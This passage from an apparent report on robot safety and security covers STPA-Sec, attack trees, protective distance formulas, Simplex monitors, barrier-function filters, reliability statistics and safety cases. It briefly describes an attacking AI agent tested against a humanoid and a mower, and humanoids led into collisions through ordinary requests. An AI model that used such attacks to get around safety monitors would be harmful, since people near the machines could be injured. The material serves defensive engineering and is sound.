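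Some safety functions switch off security. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes a car that completely disables its security system when it detects an accident, which helps protect the passengers. An attacker could therefore disable the security system by faking the signs of an accident.

### Security checks in a fast control loop

A robot arm that corrects its motors 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each correction. Suppose measuring, calculating and sending the command takes up to 0.85 milliseconds. Checking that each message is genuine adds 0.1 milliseconds, which still fits. But if a program that records events for security staff occasionally takes 0.2 milliseconds on the same processor, some corrections will come too late. Engineers therefore have to plan for the longest time a security measure can take, even if it is usually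 much faster.

Gleirscher and colleagues warn that recording events can slow critical functions or cause a deadlock, in which programs wait for each other indefinitely. Intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack, can also cause delays. Software that compares activity with known attacks is fast, but software that looks for unusual behaviour is slower and raises more false alarms. A separate computer can examine a copy of the messages without delaying a robot arm, but it will detect a harmful command only after the arm has received it.

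Some commands may not need encryption. A stop command doesn't have to be secret, but the robot must verify that it is genuine and recent. Authenticating the message without encrypting it can save some processing time.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

These conflicts are easier to settle for a machine that is harmless when stopped. If the warehouse robot can't verify that a command is genuine, it can usually stop and lose only a few minutes of work, but for some machines stopping is not safe.

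A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls over in roughly a second if someone cuts the power. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor can land with almost as much energy as a crate of the same weight dropped from that height. The person who pressed the emergency stop may be right next to it. The robot could sit down first, but only with power and working balance software, and standards for humanoids have to allow for this.

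A surgical robot can hold its instruments still, but one of them may be gripping a blood vessel. The surgical team needs a way to open the gripper and withdraw the instruments without using the robot's computer. A car that stops in a live lane, as some robotaxis did in Wuhan, depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs almost 100 metres to stop. A drone that switches off its rotors at a height of 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at up to 113 kilometres per hour.

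Each of these machines has to complete a movement before it is safe. A simple relay can cut power to a motor, but landing a drone or pulling a car over requires sensors, software and motors, and an intruder may already control some of them. For example, a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link could land in the wrong place if someone has falsified its position signal.

Gleirscher and colleagues caution that the response to a suspected attack must not be worse than the attack. A false alarm that stops a warehouse robot wastes some time, but one that cuts power to a humanoid may injure someone. Designers therefore shouldn't connect an intrusion alarm directly to the power switch of a machine that falls when it loses power.

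### Finding conflicts with STPA

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. They first list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next they identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally they look for causes, such as a false sensor reading, a software error or a controller's mistaken picture of what the machine is doing.

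The *STPA Handbook* explains the method with an aeroplane's automatic brakes. Braking is essential after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off, so analysts must always consider a command in its context. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The handbook calls these four categories provably complete, but analysts can still overlook a dangerous situation within one of them.

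Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, which has much the same steps but also includes deliberate causes. The table applies STPA-Sec to the warehouse robot's stop command.

| Stop command | Dangerous situation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A person is within reach of the moving arm | A technician sets the distance limit too low | An intruder lowers the limit |
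| Given | The robot is crossing a lane in front of a forklift | A reflection looks like an obstacle | Someone sends false signals to the scanner |
| Given too late | The arm is swinging towards a worker when the supervisor presses the stop button | Heavy network traffic delays the message | An intruder floods the network |
| Ended too soon | A worker is still reaching behind a crate | A colleague who can't see the worker restarts the robot | An intruder sends a false restart command |
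| Held too long | The arm has pinned someone against a shelf | The restart button is broken | An intruder locks operators out of the controls |

The last two rows show a conflict over requiring a login to restart the robot. A login makes it harder for an intruder to restart the arm while a worker is reaching behind a crate, but it may also keep bystanders from freeing someone the arm has pinned. The designers could require a login to restart the motors and add a mechanical lever that releases the arm's brakes, so that anyone nearby can push the arm away. If the arm is holding a heavy crate, pulling the lever could drop the crate on someone, so the analysts would have to redo the table with the lever included.

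The first two rows also conflict. A more sensitive scanner will miss fewer people but stop the robot more often for reflections. STPA does not show which risk is greater, because it is based on the worst case and does not estimate probabilities.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) cites a case study from the car industry that found STPA-Sec most useful early in a project and insufficient on its own. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, also covers security problems that do not affect safety and links the abstract diagram to real components, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020).

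### Attack trees and model checking

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as keeping a robot's arm moving when a person is near. Analysts break this goal down into steps. At an "or" branch, any one step is enough, while at an "and" branch the attacker needs all of them. Fault trees, an older method, break down accidental failures in the same way.

Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees and attack trees treat probabilities differently. Suppose the arm's stop can fail in two independent ways, with probabilities of 10 and 20 per cent. A fault tree gives a 28 per cent chance that at least one failure occurs (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2). If two attacks have those same chances of success, an attack tree gives 20 per cent, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed.

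A combined tree can expose a conflict if the same event, such as a locked door, causes harm in one branch and prevents it in another. But Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 methods for analysing safety and security together and found that none offered new ways to represent such interactions or measure the trade-off. A tree also covers only the goals analysts think of. A tree about the arm hitting a worker would leave out the danger of stopping in front of a forklift, which analysts using STPA find by asking when the stop command itself is unsafe. A tree is better than STPA at showing which steps an attacker has to combine.

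Analysts usually turn such trees into mathematical models by hand. Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, want to automate much of this work. Their software compares each step in the tree with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and suggests matches for an analyst to confirm. Each pattern becomes a rule that lists what the attacker needs and what happens if the attack succeeds. For falsified content, the rule is:

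the attacker can alter the data ∧ a channel carries the data ∧ the channel is not authenticated → the data is false

The analyst then applies the rule to a particular machine. In the main example, a satellite uses a camera to estimate its position while docking. The attack is possible if the camera's channel is not authenticated. Adding authentication makes the third condition false, and the software reports that this blocked the attack.

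A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, then tests whether the position data can ever become false, both with and without the protection. If so, it lists the steps that lead there. In temporal logic, which describes how a system can behave over time, the property is written □¬v, meaning that the violation v never happens.

The rule for flooding applies whenever an attacker can send messages on a channel that carries something the machine needs, whether or not messages are authenticated. This is consistent with the wireless stop button example, where an attacker can halt the robot even though its messages are authenticated.

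The method mainly tests whether a protection blocks an attack. Engineers would have to add a requirement to test whether the protection also interferes with a safety function. Its logic describes the order of events but not their duration, so the method cannot directly test whether the robot stops within half a second. Only 349 of the catalogue's 558 current patterns contain the information a rule needs. Hussain and colleagues also warn that an attack may appear blocked because the description of the machine is incomplete. They have published a plan for evaluating the method but no results yet.

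### One team or two?

A single team for safety and security can find conflicts early, when a design is still easy to change. For example, if a security specialist proposed requiring a login to restart the robot, a safety specialist would immediately point out that it could delay freeing a worker pinned against a shelf. Two teams that work separately until the end may discover only then that the login and rescue procedure they approved are incompatible.

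Johnson and Kelly nevertheless argue for separate teams. Joint workshops take a lot of time and depend on everyone present being competent in both fields. Security teams are often small and may not be able to attend as many meetings as safety engineers. New security patches can also arrive faster than a joint team could repeat its analysis.

The two fields also handle information differently. Safety engineers value openness, and regulators expect a clear explanation of how a machine protects people. An attacker can use the same explanation to find the machine's weaknesses, so security specialists may want to restrict who sees it.

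Johnson and Kelly propose that safety and security teams work separately but exchange specified information at agreed points. The teams would also link their records, so that when security staff change the entry for a vulnerability, safety engineers can see which hazards it affects. Johnson and Kelly describe the expected benefits but do not report a trial. Gleirscher and colleagues add that the teams need to compare their work again as the design becomes more detailed. For example, a plan to authenticate stop commands may look harmless at first, but the chip chosen later may take too long to authenticate them.

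Separate safety and security teams would probably work for the warehouse robot, because its usual safe state is simple. Security staff could change office passwords on their own but would need the safety team's approval for any change that affects messages between the stop button and the motors. A humanoid or a drone needs closer cooperation between the teams, because its response to an intrusion can injure someone. In both cases, someone needs the authority to decide whether a machine keeps running when a flaw becomes public before a patch is available. Gleirscher and colleagues write that organisations are rarely equipped to make such decisions quickly.

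## What limits the harm when a part fails or is taken over?

A joint team or two separate ones will still miss some faults in a machine and some ways to break into it, so designers also have to plan for a main computer that gives dangerous commands. They usually add a separate, simpler layer that keeps people safe whatever the main computer does. In the warehouse robot, this layer is the short chain of laser scanner, safety controller and power switch, which responds only to distance.

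The protective layer has to be simple enough for engineers to check all of it, which they can't do with a neural network with billions of parameters. It also has to be separate from the main computer, because an intruder who controls that computer controls every protection that runs on it.

### How far away must the arm stop?

With speed and separation monitoring, a robot can move quickly while people are far away but has to slow down or stop as they approach. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe this as a task for external sensing systems built into the robot's work area. The protective distance S is the shortest distance at which the arm can still stop before it reaches someone:

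S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The person moves towards the robot at speed v_h, and the robot moves towards the person at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time before the arm starts to brake, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z is the combined error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

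The formula matches the one in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* quotes that version as a sum of six distances, including separate position errors for the person and the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formulas have since moved into a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installed industrial robots.

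Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes if nobody measures it. The arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. If it slows evenly, it travels 0.15 metres while braking. The last column shows what happens if the arm takes 0.3 seconds longer to react.

| Part of the distance | Normal | With 0.3 s extra delay |
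|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm stands still, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Arm moves before braking, v_r T_r | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Arm moves while braking, B | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Undetected reach and position errors, C + Z | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Protective distance, S | 0.99 m | 1.77 m |

An overloaded processor or an intruder who floods the network could cause the delay. If the safety controller still uses a limit of 0.99 metres, a person and an arm approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second would meet after about 0.38 seconds. The arm would start to brake only after 0.4 seconds, so it would hit the person at full speed.

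A time limit on measurements can prevent much of this. Suppose the safety controller stops the arm whenever it has received no fresh measurement for 0.05 seconds. The designers then add 0.05 seconds to the reaction time, which lengthens S by 0.13 metres. Each measurement needs a time stamp or sequence number, because otherwise a steady stream of old measurements would look fresh. The limit does not reveal worn brakes, so technicians still have to measure the stopping time.

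Slowing the arm also helps. At 0.25 metres per second with the same brakes, S would be about 0.97 metres even with the extra delay. Most of that is the distance the person walks, which the robot cannot reduce. The formula also assumes that people walk. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the arm in the original example needs 1.55 metres.

Published examples can understate the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a collaborative arm moving at 5 metres per second, leaving out C and the error in the person's position. It allows 0.004 seconds to react, which covers two cycles of the robot's control loop but leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone. It also assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm that slows evenly to a stop from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, and this correction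 alone nearly doubles the calculated distance.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* leaves out the braking distance because its software aims to slow the robot early enough to avoid a stop. This may be reasonable for planning movements, but not for a final safeguard. The paper does say that the reaction time must include the longest time the software can take and allow for hardware faults.

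If the distance check fails, low weight, force and speed may still limit the injury, though they don't make a knife in the gripper safe. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts a robot in its milder class if the arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, a 10-kilogram arm has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a hundredth of that of a 60-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre per second. An intruder may be able to raise a limit that exists only as a software setting, but not one that comes from a small motor.

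### Handing control to a simpler program

Cutting the power protects people from the warehouse robot's arm, but a drone or a humanoid has to keep moving until it reaches a safe state. For such machines, engineers can use runtime assurance, which checks a controller while it runs and overrides it if necessary. The best-known design is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and a learned controller poses much the same problem.

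The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for that controller to recover. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1 metre per second, half a metre from a shelf. If it is heading 30 degrees towards the shelf, it approaches at 0.5 metres per second and will hit the shelf in one second. At 10 degrees, it will take almost three seconds. The monitor therefore has to account for the robot's heading as well as its distance from the shelf.

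A controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it is certain to recover. If engineers overestimate this region, the monitor switches away from the learned controller too late. If they underestimate it, the monitor keeps interrupting the learned controller when nothing is wrong, and the owner loses the performance that justified using it.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce these interruptions. Regions are calculated in advance for different conditions, and the monitor uses the ones that fit the robot's current situation. The monitor can also choose between several safe controllers, for example to recover faster. Switching too often can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so such systems may need a minimum time between switches.

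Jäger and colleagues tested the design on a real wheeled robot whose controller had learned to follow a path by imitating examples. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Commands were therefore at least 41 milliseconds apart, and a walking person covers about 7 centimetres in that time. They report that the design stayed safe when they introduced faults and that it protected the robot from its learned controller. "Safe" here means that the robot stayed close enough to its path and pointed in roughly the right direction. The test supports the claim that a monitor can work fast enough, but it does not show that the robot would avoid a person who steps onto the path.

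Some designs mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. This makes movement smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If the learned controller steers left around a pillar and the safe one steers right, the average of the two commands sends the robot straight into it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, since neither can cover every situation a learned component will encounter. Simplex works only if engineers can verify the monitor, which they can't do if it is a language model, like the judge in PROTEA.

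### Limiting each command

A control barrier function corrects individual commands and leaves the original controller in charge. Engineers define a safety margin h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance between the arm and a person minus a minimum gap. A safety filter then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

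dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. With α set to 2 per second, the arm may close in at up to 1 metre per second when the margin is half a metre, at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres, and not at all when it is zero. If the planned command would break this rule, the filter calculates the closest command that obeys it. As long as such a command always exists and the robot carries it out, a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

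Sometimes no such command exists. The arm in the earlier example can slow down by about 3.3 metres per second every second. If it reaches the limit while moving at 1 metre per second, it has to slow down at α times its speed. That is 2 metres per second every second when α is 2, which the arm can manage, but 4 when α is 4, which it can't. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second also uses up some of the allowance. When α is 2, the person alone uses all of it at a margin of 0.8 metres, and the arm has to back away at any smaller margin.

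Some filters avoid this problem by relaxing the rule. Bao and colleagues, who used ordinary requests to make humanoids collide despite their filters, describe several that permit a violation but penalise it in the calculation. These filters can return a command even when the safety conditions conflict, but the command may be unsafe. The robot should therefore treat any relaxation of the rule as a fault and respond, for instance by moving into its safe state.

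Jäger and colleagues describe other drawbacks. Near the limit, a filter can switch on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors. For some machines, the calculation may not finish before the next command is due. Finding a suitable h for a complicated machine is still an open problem. Some researchers use machine learning to find one, which can bring a learned component back into the safety layer.

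Simplex and barrier functions both assume that the sensors are right, the mathematical model fits the machine and the motors carry out commands. If a false laser signal hides a worker, the filter computes a large h and permits full speed. If the crate is heavier than modeled, the arm takes longer to stop than predicted. If a motor's electronics do not respond, a correct command has no effect. A robot can check some of these assumptions, for example by comparing its actual deceleration with the model's prediction. For an arm that is safe at a standstill, a scanner and a power switch depend on fewer assumptions.

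### Keeping intruders away from the controls

Security measures reduce the chance that these layers will be needed. A warehouse can keep its office computers, fleet manager and robots on separate networks, with firewalls that block everything except the few connections the work requires. An office computer infected through an email then can't send commands directly to a robot arm. This would make a flaw like the one in Universal Robots' software much harder to reach. Network separation fails if someone connects a laptop to two of the networks, and it doesn't protect a robot that accepts commands over Bluetooth.

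Each command on the robots' network should carry proof of who sent it. The sender can use a secret key to calculate a short code from the command and a number that increases with each command, and the robot repeats the calculation to check the code. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid code, and the increasing number prevents them from replaying an old restart command. Each robot needs its own key. The codes don't help if the intruder controls the fleet manager, which has the keys, so the robot should reject any command that exceeds its safety limits, even if the code is valid.

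The limits also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard covers checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes. As with the exoskeleton's updates, a checksum stored only on the robot does not protect against an intruder, so technicians need a copy elsewhere.

The programs inside a robot also need to verify each other's messages. ROS 2, a widely used open-source middleware, does not require this unless developers switch on its security features. SROS 2, a set of tools for doing so, gives each program a certificate to prove its identity and a signed list of the messages it may send and receive. A camera program can then publish images but not motor commands, so an intruder who takes over only that program can't use it to move the robot's arm. But an intruder with full control of the computer may be able to steal the other programs'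 keys.

Signed updates prevent outsiders from installing their own software, provided the manufacturer keeps its signing key safe. The robot should check the signatures of learned models as well as ordinary programs, and refuse old versions with known flaws even though their signatures are valid. A signature does not show that an update is free of mistakes or backdoors. The manufacturer can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest.

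Updates may also come too late. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, cites a public tracker on which the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These figures cover only exploited flaws, about 1 per cent of those listed, and the zero partly reflects rounding to whole days. They still suggest that a factory updating its robots twice a year can't rely on updates alone.

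If an intruder takes over, people need a way to stop or move the machine without going through the compromised computer. A stop button wired to the safety controller can do this, but a touchscreen button may not. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard also addresses the priority of local over remote control. This priority is more reliable if a physical switch on the robot disconnects remote commands. Staff also need to practise working without the robot, or managers may feel pressure to restart it before anyone knows what the intruder changed.

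### The Robot Immune System test

Intrusion detection can be combined with an automatic response. Alias Robotics sells the Robot Immune System, which includes a firewall, stricter settings, logs for investigators, and an AI agent that looks for attacks and tries to contain them. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the company, reports a test on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower. An attacking AI agent tried to reach a set of objectives on each robot, first without the product and then with it.

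| Result | Unitree G1 | Hookii mower |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached without protection | 79% | 75% |
| Objectives reached with protection | 14% | 8% |
| Time until the product flagged the attack | under 8 s | under 12 s |
| State of the robot afterwards | Still operating | Safely halted |

With the product installed, the attacker never gained full control of the humanoid's computer or overrode the mower's safety functions. This is encouraging, but the product's maker ran the test, using an attacking agent from its family of tools. Mayoral-Vilches gives no number of runs and describes the response times as illustrative. An independent team would need to repeat the test with attackers who know how the product works.

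The test also doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed, because the product added the firewall and the stricter settings at the same time. On the mower, the response included closing the open maintenance service, which Hookii could have done before selling the machine.

Other evidence for AI defenders is mixed. Mayoral-Vilches cites security contests where defending agents fixed 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents broke in 28.3 per cent of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion. He acknowledges that a defending agent gives attackers another target. An agent that can change keys and close connections would be very useful to an intruder who took it over.

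Even if the response times are accurate, detection is too slow to replace the safety stop. The product may need 8 seconds to flag an attack, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel 8 metres in that time. The safety chain in the earlier example has to stop the arm within 0.4 seconds.

### Layers that fail together

Even a small share of common-cause failures can cancel most of the benefit of a second layer. Each of the two stop channels described at the start fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If 2 per cent of each channel's failures also disabled the other, both would fail together about once in five million hours, or 2,000 times as often.

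Duplicate computers don't solve this problem for learned components, because two copies of the same person detector will miss the same crouching worker. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for using different algorithms or kinds of sensors, which are less likely to fail in the same way. The table shows what several layers of the warehouse robot might share.

| Shared part | Layers that depend on it | What could disable or mislead them together | Possible remedy |
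|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Safety stop, Simplex monitor, barrier function | Dirt, or false laser signals | A bumper that stops the robot on contact |
| Main computer | Learned controller, barrier function, intrusion detection | A crash, or an intruder with full control | Run the barrier function on the safety controller |
| Power supply | Main computer, safety controller, wireless link | A voltage surge | Separate supplies, and brakes that engage without power |
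| Network | Remote stop, fleet manager, updates, outside logs | A broken switch, or a flood of messages | A wired stop button and a time limit on lost contact |
| Technician's laptop | Distance limit, firewall rules, safe controller | A wrong setting, or a stolen password | A key switch that blocks changes to safety settings |

Some of these remedies create new connections between parts. For example, a safety controller that also runs the barrier function needs more software and more data from the main computer, which makes it harder to check. A bumper works even when the scanner cannot detect anything, but it reacts only after contact, so it protects people only if the robot is moving slowly enough to stop before it crushes someone.

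The laptop that technicians connect to the robot is easy to overlook because they may use it only a few times a year. The Triton intruders reached the safety controllers through a similar engineering computer. A key switch on the robot would keep an intruder from changing the settings until a technician unlocked them, but only if technicians lock them again afterwards.

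## How can anyone show that such a system is safe enough?

The warehouse robot's safety stop and its backups protect people only if they fail as rarely as their designers claim. The usual calculations from component data don't cover design mistakes. Running complete machines and counting their failures would cover them, but it can take thousands of years to confirm failure rates as low as safety functions require.

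### How long must a test run?

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

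Performance Level e requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this takes about 30 million hours without such a failure. Running continuously, one machine would need about 3,400 years to reach that total, and 10,000 machines would need 125 days. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47 million hours. The testers also have to trigger the stop regularly, because otherwise a broken stop would go unnoticed until someone needed it.

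*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that testing can't practically show that systems such as flight controls are reliable enough. If the allowed chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a system that just meets that limit would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

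Testing takes so long partly because the most frequent faults show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports data from one command and control system in which almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a program has run for a year without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another year without failing.

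Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars for RAND, a US research institute. Human drivers in the US cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

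In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that fleet size matters, and Waymo has already driven 220 million miles. But a company should deploy 100,000 cars only after deciding that they are safe enough, so the miles those cars drive can't inform that decision.

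Some systems are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The warehouse robot's safety controller would save little test time in the way Butler and Finelli describe, because it processes new scanner measurements many times a second.

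### When failure-free hours stop counting

The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change the rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. If a manufacturer updates 10,000 robots every month and they run around the clock, each version accumulates about 7.3 million hours. Even if no failures occur, this shows only that the rate is below about four failures per ten million hours, and the count starts again with the next version. The manufacturer can argue that a small update leaves the stop function unchanged, but the safety claim then depends on that argument as well as on the hours.

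The rate also depends on where the robot works. Thirty million hours of operation in warehouses with high shelves provide little evidence of how safe the robot would be in a warehouse where staff crouch all day. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

Against an attacker, the calculation fails completely, because a clean record may mean only that nobody has tried to break in.

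In a message Jones quotes, Strigini accepts that conditions normally change. He still finds the calculation useful because, if the evidence could not support a claim even under constant conditions, the claim is clearly too optimistic.

### One flaw in a thousand robots

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and each has independent faults that stop it working once in a million hours. The company will see a failure about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks, almost always in a single robot. Now suppose the robots share a software flaw that an unusual message from the fleet manager triggers once in a million hours. Each robot still fails equally often on average, but all 1,000 fail together, about once in 114 years if the message is sent only by accident. An attacker who knows the flaw could send it at any time.

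Shared flaws also make large tests less informative than one would expect from the number of hours. If 10,000 robots are tested from March to July, none will show a fault that appears only on 29 February. Robots in similar warehouses also repeat many of the same situations.

In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, several versions of the software written by separate teams were more reliable together than one version alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so if one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the very low failure rates that flight controls need.

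### Simulations, break-in tests and proofs

Simulation lets engineers concentrate on rare situations. They can show the warehouse robot's software a crouching worker 100,000 times, with different clothing and lighting, without endangering anyone. To calculate an hourly failure rate from the results, they also need to know how often the robot meets crouching workers. If the software misses one in 1,000 and the robot meets ten an hour, it will miss one about every 100 hours.

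Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers make very long simulated tests possible. Engineers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulation and the program that decides whether the system passed each test. The simulation may leave out what causes trouble in practice, such as glare from a wet floor.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a machine with the owner's permission. A break-in proves that the machine has a flaw, but specialists who fail to break in may have lacked the time, skill or luck to find one.

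Comparing two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. If each team finds ten flaws and five are the same, the standard estimate is 20 flaws in total (10 × 10 / 5), of which five remain unknown. This is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Retesting after repairs is still worthwhile, since it can show whether the known attacks have stopped working.

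Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case, including cases no tester thought of. This is feasible for small programs, such as one that cuts the power whenever the measured distance falls below a limit. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings. If the description assumes correct distance measurements, the proof does not cover a dirty scanner or a false laser signal. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

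### A safety case for the robot's stop

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so engineers combine the results of several in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The claims state what must be true for the system to be safe, and the argument explains why the evidence supports them.

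For the warehouse robot, the main claim could be that the arm stops before it reaches anyone walking towards it, and that this function has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The argument is that every part of the safety chain works and nothing else can override the chain. The table breaks this down into separate claims and shows the assumptions about attackers behind each one.

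| Claim | Evidence | Security assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The distance limit is long enough | Calculation, and stopping times measured with a full crate | Nobody has lowered the limit |
| The scanner detects a person at that distance | Tests with dark clothing, crouching people and dust | Nobody is sending false laser signals |
| The safety controller reacts in time | Proof of its program, and timing tests on the actual chip | The robot runs the program that the engineers verified |
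| The switch and brakes stop the arm | Component failure data, two channels and regular self-tests | Nobody has disabled the self-tests |
| The main computer cannot prevent the stop | Wiring diagrams, and tests in which it demands full speed | No network route leads to the safety controller |

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for the assumptions in the last column, so each one needs its own evidence, such as a penetration test or a key switch that blocks changes to the settings. The safety case should also state what it leaves out, such as people who run towards the arm.

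A safety case can become invalid without any change to the robot. If someone publishes a way to install false updates, the engineers can no longer assume that the safety controller is running the program they verified. They have to repair the flaw, find other evidence or take the robot out of service. A dynamic safety case is one that its owners revise in this way throughout a machine's life. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping products compliant as they change, cites two studies of the idea.

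UL 4600 (third edition, cited by Feng and colleagues), a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case. It lists topics the case must address and requires an independent assessment. Companies must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the product is in use, that one of their claims was wrong. The standard does not set a minimum number of test miles or prescribe a design. This flexibility suits new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on how critical the assessor is.

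### Assurance for learned components

Engineers can't prove that a person detector is correct, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a person looks like in an image. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for such a component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If the model does not meet a requirement during verification, the developers return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more images.

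Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. To make this measurable, the developers require that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A network that detected nobody would meet this requirement, so the developers need a separate limit on missed pedestrians. The warehouse robot's developers would have to specify how many crouching people the training and test images must contain.

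The requirements for a learned component can be less demanding if another part of the system provides protection. The laser scanner stops the arm without using the person detector, so a missed person is less dangerous than if the detector controlled the stop. Hawkins and colleagues also say that developers who count on a person to catch mistakes must account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

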